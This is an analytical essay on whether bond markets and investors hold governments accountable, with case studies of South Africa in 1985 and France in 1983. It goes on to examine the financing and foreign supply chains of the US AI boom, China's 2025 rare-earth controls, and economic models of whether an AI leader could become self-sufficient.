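In all of this research, investors respond to what they expect to lose. An unfunded tax cut that harms nobody abroad can sharply raise a government's bond yield, as Truss's did, while a cheap war that kills many foreigners may leave the yield unchanged. The people harmed by a war may own no bonds to sell. "Accountability" is therefore an odd name for market pressure, though Keohane defended the term in a disagreement with the legal scholar Richard Stewart.

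In a paper on accountability and globalization for a seminar on global administrative law, Stewart wanted to reserve the term "accountability" for relationships with three features. It must be clear who answers to whom, the powerful party must have specific duties to explain itself, and the other party must have a right to judge and punish. Elections and courts qualify, but markets do not, because a bondholder can sell but has no general right to make a president explain an invasion. Stewart instead classed market pressure among other measures that make the powerful more responsive.

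In his reply, *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop* (2006), Keohane granted that this difference was real but denied that one definition could be correct and another false. He preferred to call Stewart's group "specific accountability", and to put markets, reputation and criticism by peers under "diffuse accountability". He thought the two differed mainly in power, meaning how far one side could affect the other by providing or withholding resources. Voters can remove leaders from office, while markets usually only constrain them. But these are tendencies along a scale, and a normally weak mechanism can be strong in a particular case. Keohane's example was tenured professors, who have more to fear from their peers' opinions than from their supervisors.

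Keohane's scale describes the cases well, since market pressure helped to end Truss's premiership but only made Trump suspend some tariffs. However, it does not address whether the pressure serves the right people. In *Accountability in World Politics*, a lecture published the same year, Keohane (2006) argued that disputes over accountability are often really about who gets to demand it. He distinguished internal accountability, to those who authorize or finance an organization, from external accountability, to those its actions affect. Bondholders belong mostly to the first group because they provide money, while an Iraqi civilian in 2003 belonged only to the second. Keohane considered external accountability more important morally, and he acknowledged that the rich control financial markets almost by definition.

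MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, describes proxies, often campaign groups, that can act for people who have no power of their own, and the danger that these proxies' interests differ from those of the people they claim to represent. Investors are at best accidental proxies, because they do not claim to speak for a war's victims and will stop helping once their own money is safe.

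Market judgments can also reach voters, who have a right to an explanation from their government. Mosley finds that across a large sample of countries, a downgrade by a rating agency is associated with a fall in the government's approval. Voters may treat the downgrade as evidence that the government is to blame for a poor economy. This links market pressure to elections, but it informs the government's own voters, not the foreigners its policies may harm.

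### South Africa's debt standstill, 1985

Foreign banks lent to South Africa through decades of apartheid, the system of racial rule that denied the black majority the vote. Some investors left after police massacres in 1960 and 1976, but lending recovered both times. By 1985 the country owed about $24 billion abroad. Well over half was due within a year, so the country relied on banks to keep renewing their loans.

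A revolt in South Africa's black townships had been spreading since September 1984, and on 20 July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency in much of the country. At the end of the month Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, decided to stop renewing its loans. Investors expected President P. W. Botha to announce major reforms in a speech on 15 August, but he defiantly refused. Other banks followed Chase. The rand fell from about 50 American cents in July to about 35 in late August. The government closed the currency and stock markets, and on 1 September it suspended repayments on about $14 billion of debt.

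Chase's chairman, Willard Butcher, later said the bank had acted to protect its own assets and had not been trying to change South Africa. But opponents of apartheid had made those assets less valuable. The revolt made it less certain that South Africa could repay. In the United States, students, churches and unions pressed institutions to sell shares in companies that operated there, and some cities and states refused to deal with banks that lent to its government. Suppose a bank earned a 1% margin on $400 million of South African loans, or $4 million a year. If the loans cost it $5 million a year in profit from American customers, they were a bad investment even if South Africa repaid them in full.

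The revolt was probably more important than the foreign campaign. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that announcements of boycotts and divestment had little effect on the share prices of companies with South African business or on the country's own markets. But share prices are a poor guide to whether a bank will renew a three-month loan. *Domestic Political Unrest and Sovereign Bond Ratings in the Developing World* (2024) covers 94 cases of unrest in up to 60 developing countries between 1996 and 2018. Countries with unrest often suffered downgrades, but non-violent unrest did not appear to be the cause. If lenders in 1985 viewed unrest as these rating agencies later did, peaceful protest inside South Africa would not have frightened them much, and campaigners would have had to impose costs on the banks directly.

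The banks did not share the campaigners' aims for long. In October 1985 the churchmen Desmond Tutu and Beyers Naudé asked the banks to agree to new repayment terms only if the government resigned in favour of an interim one. The banks settled in early 1986 without that condition. That June, Botha extended the state of emergency to the whole country.

The longer-term effect was larger. With little new foreign lending, South Africa had to export more than it imported to repay its debts, which held back growth. The US Congress added financial coercion in October 1986 by banning new loans and investment. In February 1990 Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, legalized the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela. The end of the Cold War and continued resistance inside the country also pushed him towards negotiations. The loss of credit made apartheid more expensive to maintain, but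 did not end it by itself.

Defenders of market pressure can say that the banks' motives hardly mattered to black South Africans, who could not vote the government out. A restraint that works for selfish reasons, and only some of the time, may still be better than none. Keohane makes a similar argument about debt in his lecture. Democracies tend to spend now and leave the bill to people too young to vote or not yet born, and lenders who charge more as debt grows may limit that abuse without meaning to.

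### France in 1983

The same fear of losses can defeat a programme that voters chose and that does foreigners no obvious harm. François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981, and his Socialist Party won a parliamentary majority in June. They had promised to reduce unemployment by spending more. The government raised the minimum wage and family benefits, hired more public workers, shortened the working week, and nationalized large industrial companies and most of the banks.

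France's trading partners were in or near recession, so its imports grew faster than its exports. Inflation was well above Germany's. The franc belonged to the European Monetary System, in which governments agreed to keep their exchange rates within narrow limits, and investors kept betting that France would have to devalue. It did in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983. Germany also raised the value of the mark each time, so the franc lost nearly a quarter of its value against the mark in total.

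In March 1983 Mitterrand spent more than a week deciding whether to leave the system and let the franc float. Some of his advisers wanted him to, so that he could continue the expansion behind import restrictions. The head of the Treasury, Michel Camdessus, warned that the country had few reserves left and that a floating franc might fall by about a fifth, which would have raised the cost of imports and of France's foreign debt. Mitterrand stayed in, and his finance minister, Jacques Delors, announced tax increases and spending cuts worth about 2% of GDP. The government also limited the money French tourists could take abroad to 2,000 francs a year.

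Investors were one of several sources of pressure on Mitterrand. Germany agreed to raise the mark as part of the March settlement and wanted France to bring down inflation in return. Mitterrand also valued European cooperation, and some of his ministers had wanted to slow the expansion since 1981. But without the run on the franc, he would not have had to choose in March.

The episode fits Mosley's finding that market pressure is strong but narrow. Mitterrand kept the nationalized companies, the fifth week of paid holiday and retirement at 60. But he gave up trying to create jobs through higher spending, a central promise of his campaign, and unemployment continued to rise. Many of the people selling francs were foreigners with no vote in France or wealthy French savers whose candidates had lost.

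Even if the expansion was failing anyway and investors only made its costs visible sooner, voters could have judged those costs for themselves at the parliamentary elections due in 1986. Inflation of over 10% did hurt French workers too, and a country cannot go on importing more than it can pay for. The United States could do more harm abroad than France, yet markets put less pressure on it. When it invaded Iraq in 2003, it had no exchange rate to defend and lenders were eager for dollars, so it had far more freedom to ignore investors.

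## Foreign money and supplies in the American AI boom, 2025–2026

The United States could borrow easily during the Iraq War because the world wanted dollars. Its lead in AI has since given foreigners another reason to invest there, but its AI companies need equipment and materials that the country cannot make for itself. So far, AI has made the United States more dependent on foreign suppliers. It has also changed the kind of foreign money the country attracts, without reducing the amount.

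The American lead is clearest in computing power. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that in mid-2025 about 75% of the world's high-performance clusters of AI chips were in the United States and 15% were in China. The two countries are closer in AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models among the 164 frontier models released in 2025, though the count does not measure quality.

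### Paying for the data centres

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, largely on AI data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is more than 2% of American GDP. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

Until recently the companies could easily pay for such projects from the cash their businesses earned. In the first nine months of 2025 they took in $402 billion from operations and invested $257 billion. In the same months of 2026 they took in $498 billion and invested $497 billion, according to the Turkish finance site Hisse.net's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the earlier period and nothing in the later one. By the third quarter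 only Microsoft had cash left after its investments. The other three were together $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The companies are therefore raising more from investors. These four and the software company Oracle had sold $370.7 billion of bonds by 4 November, about a fifth of all investment-grade corporate bonds sold in the United States this year (Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*). Wells Fargo analysts estimate that bonds paid for about a third of this year's AI capital spending, a larger share than in the 1990s telecommunications boom (Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*). Protos' *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the borrowing, $214 billion, probably because it covers different companies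 or kinds of debt.

Companies can fund a third of the spending with bonds even though their operating cash nearly covers all of it, because they also pay dividends, repay old debts and borrow before they build. Some are also selling new shares. In October, Meta announced a plan to raise $95 billion that way.

Lenders have begun to charge more, but the increase barely affects the largest companies. Mint reports that the extra yield on investment-grade corporate bonds over Treasuries rose from 0.74 to 0.95 percentage points in a year. That adds about $50 million a year to the interest on a $25 billion bond like the one Microsoft sold in October, while Microsoft plans capital spending of $170 billion. Weaker borrowers pay considerably more. Insuring $100 million of debt owed by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, cost more than $10 million a year in October.

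Shareholders have been harsher than lenders. The big four lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, yet none announced spending cuts in response. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

### The laboratories and Gulf money

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced models, have no older business to fund them. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, at a time when its annual revenue was running at about $20 billion. A few months later OpenAI gave investors a lower computing target of about $600 billion by 2030. Its revenue has grown quickly, but it still needs a great deal of outside capital.

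Much of this capital comes from abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese group, led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025. When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, was one of the two lead investors. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, also invested.

Gulf governments have promised far more than this. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about a quarter of its GDP every year, so the pledge is better read as a diplomatic gesture than as a spending plan. MGX was also a founding investor in Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres that Chatham House describes as apparently dormant. The think tank adds that the war with Iran has made the Gulf states' long-term commitment to AI less certain.

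These investors could gain some influence over the laboratories. In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. He also acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments some soft power over the company.

The influence of the Emirates and Saudi Arabia over Washington is harder to separate from ordinary bargaining. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to state-backed companies in the two countries. Both governments had promised large investments, but they also needed American chips and military protection, so in Grant and Keohane's terms this was bargaining rather than accountability.

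### Foreign owners of American shares

Foreigners have far more money in American shares than in AI laboratories. In *The whole world is long America*, published in The Business Times, Ruchir Sharma, the chair of Rockefeller International, puts their shareholdings at $25 trillion, almost a fifth of the market. This is more than two and a half times what they hold in Treasuries.

Private foreign investors bought a net $282 billion of American shares in 2024 and $781 billion in the year to May 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury International Capital Data for May* (2026). Their net purchases of longer-term Treasuries fell from $517 billion to $324 billion between the same two periods. AI explains much of the appeal of American shares, though foreigners buy shares in other industries too.

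Most of this money does not go directly to AI companies. When a Canadian pension fund buys existing Nvidia shares, it pays another shareholder, not Nvidia. But demand raises the share price, so a company that later issues new shares gets more for each. A higher price also makes shares worth more as pay for staff, which saves the company cash.

Foreign shareholders are also less dangerous to the United States than foreign lenders in one respect, because a company never has to repay its shareholders. The government must repay a bond on a fixed date, and in 1985 South Africa needed banks to renew its loans every few months. Shareholders who want to leave must find a buyer and take the loss if the price has fallen. Foreigners would therefore bear more of the loss in an AI crash than they did in 2008, when much of their money was in safe American debt.

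However, inflows of foreign money can fall quickly. Foreigners bought a net $182 billion of American shares and fund holdings in June 2026 but only $3.7 billion in July, according to newmoney's *Ρεκόρ 942 δισ. δολαρίων οι ξένες επενδύσεις στις αμερικανικές μετοχές*.

### If AI shares fell

A crash would affect most Americans through their household wealth. Sharma notes that Americans' shares are now worth about three times their annual disposable income, and he calculates that a 25% fall in the market would reduce consumer spending by about 2%. This implies that households would spend two to three cents less for every dollar they lost, and that GDP would fall by roughly 1.4% before any effects on jobs or investment. Sharma's calculation covers all shares, so a fall confined to AI companies would do less damage.

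Tax revenue would also fall. Investors owe capital gains tax when they sell at a profit, and technology workers owe income tax on the shares they receive as pay. Federal revenue from capital gains fell from about $127 billion for 2000 to $49 billion for 2002, after the technology crash. Corporate tax revenue might fall less at first, because companies that stopped building data centres would lose a large deduction. Since 2025, they have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. The government would still probably have to borrow more just as the economy slowed.

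The effect on the dollar is less predictable. In past scares, foreigners bought Treasuries and the dollar rose. George Saravelos, head of currency research at Deutsche Bank, thinks the dollar may now follow the flow of money into shares instead, according to United Daily News' *外資買進美股罕見超過美債*. If foreigners sold 2% of their American shares and took the money home, they would have to exchange $500 billion for other currencies. But the dollar does not always fall when foreigners sell shares. In the last quarter of 2021, the worst on record for foreign purchases, they sold a net $319.5 billion of American shares and funds (Peck (2026), in *Foreign investors are loving the U.S. stock market*), but the dollar rose slightly as investors expected higher American interest rates.

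A crash would therefore be expensive for the government, but investors could restrain its policy only if they sold in response to that policy. The sales this autumn followed disappointing company results and worries about interest rates, neither of which Trump could reverse as he had reversed the tariffs in April 2025. Still, the more Americans' wealth depends on AI shares, the more a president risks by adopting a policy that alarms shareholders, so investors have probably gained some influence.

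Investors may use their influence mainly to protect AI companies. Reuters reports that the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections made some investors worry about tougher AI regulation. If shares fell whenever Congress considered such rules, market pressure would favour the companies over people their products might harm.

The last technology crash did not make the American government more cautious abroad. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, after share prices had collapsed and large companies such as WorldCom had failed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how capital spending by American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002.

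Investors have more influence over the pace of AI development. If they stopped buying AI companies' bonds and new shares, some data centres would not be built. China is less exposed to this because, by Chatham House's figures, its government supplied about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in Chinese AI in 2025. Chatham House suggests that the US government might also come to see AI companies as too important to fail and take over part of their spending. It would then have to raise the money by taxing or borrowing, and would depend on investors for whatever it borrowed.

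### How other countries supply an AI chip

More money cannot immediately replace a missing supplier. Nvidia designs its advanced chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors. TSMC prints the circuits with machines that project patterns onto silicon using extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of this memory, and the American company Micron supplies the rest. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

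China refines raw materials earlier in the supply chain. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, used in lasers and power equipment for data centres, and processes 90% of the world's rare earths. Chipmakers use rare earths in polishing materials and in protective coatings for their machinery.

Akimitsu compares these stages using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each supplier's market share:

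index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A market with one supplier scores 10,000 for concentration, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu calculates scores of about 1,150 for the use of AI models, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market. Gallium scores 9,804, but that figure measures concentration among countries, not companies. Public debate about monopoly in AI has mostly been about the models, which are the least concentrated part of the chain.

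Akimitsu also explains why price is a poor measure of the danger. If an input makes up 0.1% of a product's cost, tripling its price raises that cost by only 0.2%, which a buyer can easily afford. But if the input has no substitute and becomes unavailable, for example because nobody is allowed to sell it, production stops.

Some of the figures are rough. Akimitsu's estimate that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors and similar chips relies on research from 2021, before TSMC began production in Arizona. The Arizona plant made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but TSMC still had to send Blackwell wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

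These dependencies carry different risks. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support and buy American technology, so they have strong reasons to keep supplying. ASML's machines contain American parts, which helped Washington stop the company from selling its most advanced models to China. The greater danger in Taiwan is a Chinese blockade or invasion that would stop exports. China has much less reason to protect American industry, and in 2025 it used its position as a supplier to put direct pressure on the United States.

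### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his tariffs, China began requiring exporters to obtain a licence for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. The rule covered sales to every country.

Officials approved few licences at first, and in May China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped production of its Explorer at a Chicago factory for a week that month because it could not get enough magnets. Cars use them in many small motors, including those for seats and windscreen wipers, so a shortage of one cheap part can stop a manufacturer from finishing a car.

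| Date in 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | Requires licences for seven rare earths | Has just announced new tariffs |
| 12 May | Promises to lift its recent trade restrictions | Cuts its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% |
| Late May | Still approves few licences | Restricts exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane |
| 10 June | Agrees to speed up licences | Agrees to lift its May restrictions |
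| Mid-July | Is exporting more magnets again | Says Nvidia can resume sales of its H20 chip to China |
| 29 September | | Extends its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones |
| 9–10 October | Announces controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods | Threatens an extra 100% tariff |
| 30 October | Agrees to suspend the October controls for a year | Agrees to suspend the blacklist extension for a year and cut tariffs by 10 points |

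The October rules went much further than the April ones. A factory outside China would have needed the Chinese government's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. China had borrowed the method from the United States, which already controlled who could buy foreign products on the basis of the American technology in them.

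The concession on Nvidia's H20 matters most for AI, because the United States had blocked sales of the chip in April to slow China's AI development. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had included the chip in its deal over magnets. The United States also suspended the blacklist extension about a month after adopting it, which is even clearer evidence of Chinese leverage. The tariff cut in May is weaker evidence, because Trump had other reasons to want a deal.

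China did not get everything it wanted. The United States kept most of its new tariffs and its export controls on Nvidia's best chips. The two countries agreed to a truce because the United States could threaten Chinese industry in return, which Britain could not do to the United States during the Suez crisis.

The truce left China's April licensing rules in place and suspended the October rules only until 10 November 2026, so Beijing could ask for something in exchange for renewing the suspension. China agreed to make licences easier to obtain but kept the power to refuse them.

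### Coercion through a chokepoint

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for governments' use of economic networks against those who rely on them. A state that controls a central point in a network can use it as a chokepoint to cut others off, or it can gather information about what passes through. The United States had done both through the dollar payment system.

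In August 2025 Farrell and Newman argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington now had to live with other countries' chokepoints as well. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as admitting in June that rivals could hold America's industrial dependence "over our head". Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States was reducing its own threats to persuade others not to cripple parts of the American economy. They also thought the Trump administration was making the problem worse by dismissing officials with the expertise to manage it. The October truce fitted their account.

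China's controls were a government decision rather than market discipline. Chinese magnet makers had not lost confidence in American customers and would gladly have kept selling to them, but their government stopped them, and it could let them resume once Washington made concessions. A government can usually attract lenders in the bond market by offering higher interest, but American buyers such as Ford could not obtain an export licence by offering a higher price for magnets.

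Share prices still added to the pressure. The S&P 500 fell by 2.7% on 10 October 2025, when Trump threatened the 100% tariff. But investors were reacting to a conflict between two governments, and they might have welcomed any settlement, even one that gave China more than Trump was willing to concede.

### Whether the dependence is temporary

Supporters of American technology controls can reply that dependence in 2026 matters little if AI soon ends it. Farrell thinks a similar belief influenced the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports to China. Some officials expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Farrell infers that they cared most about an AI that could improve itself. If the United States built such an AI first, its systems could speed up research in every field, and any leverage over China it had used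 up in the process would hardly matter.

Farrell doubted that AGI was close and expected the technology to be hard for any one country to control. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote, which weakens his first objection more than his second. Exports of chips and designs can still help a rival catch up, and companies that need foreign customers have a reason to keep exporting.

The dependence may also shrink for more ordinary reasons. Akimitsu finds that the mineral reserves he can measure are spread more widely than the refineries, so other countries could build refineries of their own. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Chatham House argues that using a chokepoint gives those it hurts a reason to find alternatives, and that China now risks losing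 its hold on mineral processing. This also applies to American controls, because China is trying to build its own version of ASML's machines.

So far, however, the AI boom has increased American demand for these supplies faster than new producers have replaced them. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries could supply some of the power, but they need refined silicon, rare-earth magnets and graphite, and China is the main processor of all three.

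This growth is consistent with the view that dependence is temporary, since a country that meant to make everything at home would first have to import many of the machines to do it. But while it is building, it has more to lose from a cut in supplies. In 2025 China won concessions by restricting materials worth very little compared with the industries that used them.

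## Whether an AI leader could do without outside money and goods

AI and robots might one day remove the weakness that China exploited in 2025. A state would reach AI self-sufficiency if they let it produce what it needs without foreign lenders, suppliers or workers. No state is close to this, so researchers can study it only through models and thought experiments. Most of these concern whether the leader in AI could grow far larger than everyone else, which is a slightly different question because a state could produce most of the world's output and still need something it cannot make.

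### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson makes the case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he describes as speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and if two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson thinks AI that could do both mental and physical work would break this pattern. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with an equation:

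Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size drives growth. The equation implies that the growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy that is 50% larger has a 50% higher growth rate.

Suppose the world consists of two blocs that don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology. They start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001, so they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

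| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger bloc gains 9 percentage points of world output in the first ten years and 24 in the next six. The equation gives it infinite output before the end of year 17. This is impossible, so the equation can describe only the approach to very fast growth. Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce almost everything, and he thinks physical limits would allow much faster doubling.

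Trade is the first difficulty Davidson considers. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can exclude other countries without this risk. Davidson thinks a leader could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but their alliance relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so it does not make any member self-sufficient.

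Davidson accepts that no country can make every essential product. He imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and he argues that it might accept the loss because its fast-growing economy would soon recover.

His equation suggests that this depends heavily on timing. If the larger bloc in the example cut its output from 60 to 20 at the start, its growth rate would fall from 6% to 2%, and it would need 33 years to get back to 60. If it waited until output had reached 1,500 and then lost two-thirds of it, it would recover in 16 months. Real factories might recover faster once they had replaced the missing parts, but only a state that was already far ahead could break with the rest of the world without a long setback. Davidson thinks gradual separation is more likely than a sudden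 one.

The objection he finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology through trade, copying, theft or hiring. A buyer can take a robot apart, and a foreign laboratory can rent a model and train its own on the answers. Even an announcement can help competitors, as when OpenAI revealed in 2024 that its o1 model improved with more computing time per answer. The leader would also have plenty of AI but only a minority of the world's factories, machines and manual workers. American companies would therefore earn most by selling AI services to manufacturers abroad, such as German ones, who would build the new robots in Germany.

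Copying could still be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI made a century of progress in a year, foreign engineers who took a year to copy a product would end up a century behind. But a country whose own AI was only slightly behind could copy much faster than human engineers.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to forbid profitable exports and accept a smaller economy in the short run. He thinks an American-led alliance might do this against authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on AI chips, or a small group might do it after seizing power. Until the effort succeeded, the leader would give up foreign revenue while still needing foreign goods.

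### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, uses a more detailed model to examine when an early lead in AI becomes self-reinforcing, so that no realistic policy would let the follower catch up. The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour.

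Each gap can shrink as the follower copies and builds, but the gaps also feed one another. Better AI spreads more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. When hardware is plentiful, the leader pulls away if:

β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use change on their own, and both are negative if the follower tends to catch up. If each gap closes at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the gap widens.

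A shortage of hardware slows this process, but the leader can still pull away by spending its higher income on more hardware. It can also pull away through what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which its AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap grows by itself, making λx positive.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. In half of them, he assumed that investment moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, and in the other half, that capital builds up slowly from savings. The table shows how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

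| Leader's head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The blocs converged in only 20% to 24% of simulations, regardless of the leader's head start or the speed of investment. Slow investment made extreme gaps less common but hardly changed how often the leader pulled away. Varying the speed of investment is the closest the model comes to testing financial restraint, and the results suggest that scarce capital would delay a leader but not stop it.

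These percentages depend heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Under the model's stability conditions, the leader always pulls away when λx is positive. Of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possibilities, not a forecast.

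He also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer. The medium-strength version of one package of measures, which restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 6% of cases with one. Controlling a chokepoint therefore gives a follower much less power if the leader's AI is already improving itself.

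In Davidson's account the leader needs more than half of world output, whereas in Sytsma's model a leader can start with a modest lead if the feedback is strong enough. Diffusion is the main obstacle in both. But the blocs in Sytsma's model produce a single good and do not trade goods with each other, so the model leaves out shortages of particular goods such as magnets or memory chips. Even a 100-fold lead in this model is therefore not evidence that a state could manage without foreign supplies.

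### Doubts about explosive growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth greatly. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2023 survey of European economists in which 64% thought AI would raise world growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, though many of them added that the increase would be smaller than the answer they had chosen. The other 36% expected no change.

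An earlier RAND model produces similar figures even on optimistic assumptions. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. In the second, growth averages 4% to 6% a year until 2045, although a few simulations produce far more. At 5% a year, an economy takes 14 years to double, which is much too slow for the kind of divergence Davidson describes.

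The main reason for doubt is that growth may depend on whatever AI cannot speed up. Sytsma cites Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who found that AI could greatly increase innovation but that a few tasks that still need people might cap the growth rate. He also cites William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2021 that an economic singularity, meaning essentially unlimited growth, was not near.

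*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that change would be much faster. It estimates that the amount of mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, so research effort would surge once the two were comparable. It expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Factories and mines also take time to build, so rapid progress in research would not immediately make a state self-sufficient.

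### Debt

Suppose the optimists are right and the leader's economy grows at 15% a year. Its government owes 120% of GDP, close to the American figure if debt to the government's own trust funds is included, and balances its budget before interest. If it pays 3.5% on all its debt, Blanchard's debt equation implies that the ratio falls to 71% after five years. At 17% interest, the ratio rises to 131%. So fast growth frees the government from bondholders only if they do not demand much higher interest.

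Chow and colleagues argue that they probably would. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend. Expecting AI to kill everyone would have the same effect, because there would be no point in saving. A standard formula for the growth case is:

r = δ + γg

In this formula, r is the interest rate after inflation, δ measures people's impatience, and g is the growth of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If δ is 2%, γ is 1 and consumption grows at 15%, the interest rate is 17%. With these values of δ and γ, the interest rate stays two percentage points above the growth rate however fast the economy grows.

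The government could manage this, since a primary surplus of about 2.1% of GDP would stabilize its debt while its tax base doubled every five years. But nobody knows what γ would be in such an economy. If γ were 2, the interest rate would be 32%, and without a surplus the debt would reach 239% of GDP in five years. If γ were 0.5, the rate would be 9.5% and the debt would fall to 94% of GDP.

Chow and colleagues support their argument with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher inflation-adjusted interest rates tended to come before faster growth. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. All this evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth, though, and people might behave differently if growth reached 15%.

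Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on what the growth produces. If growth means more of the same food and clothes, a richer person gains little from each extra dollar. But if AI leads to new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more to buy them, and interest rates would rise less.

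Investors' behaviour so far gives the theory little direct support. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied American government bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or limitless abundance less likely. But their sample has only 15 events, and yields began falling before the releases, so other news may explain part of the decline.

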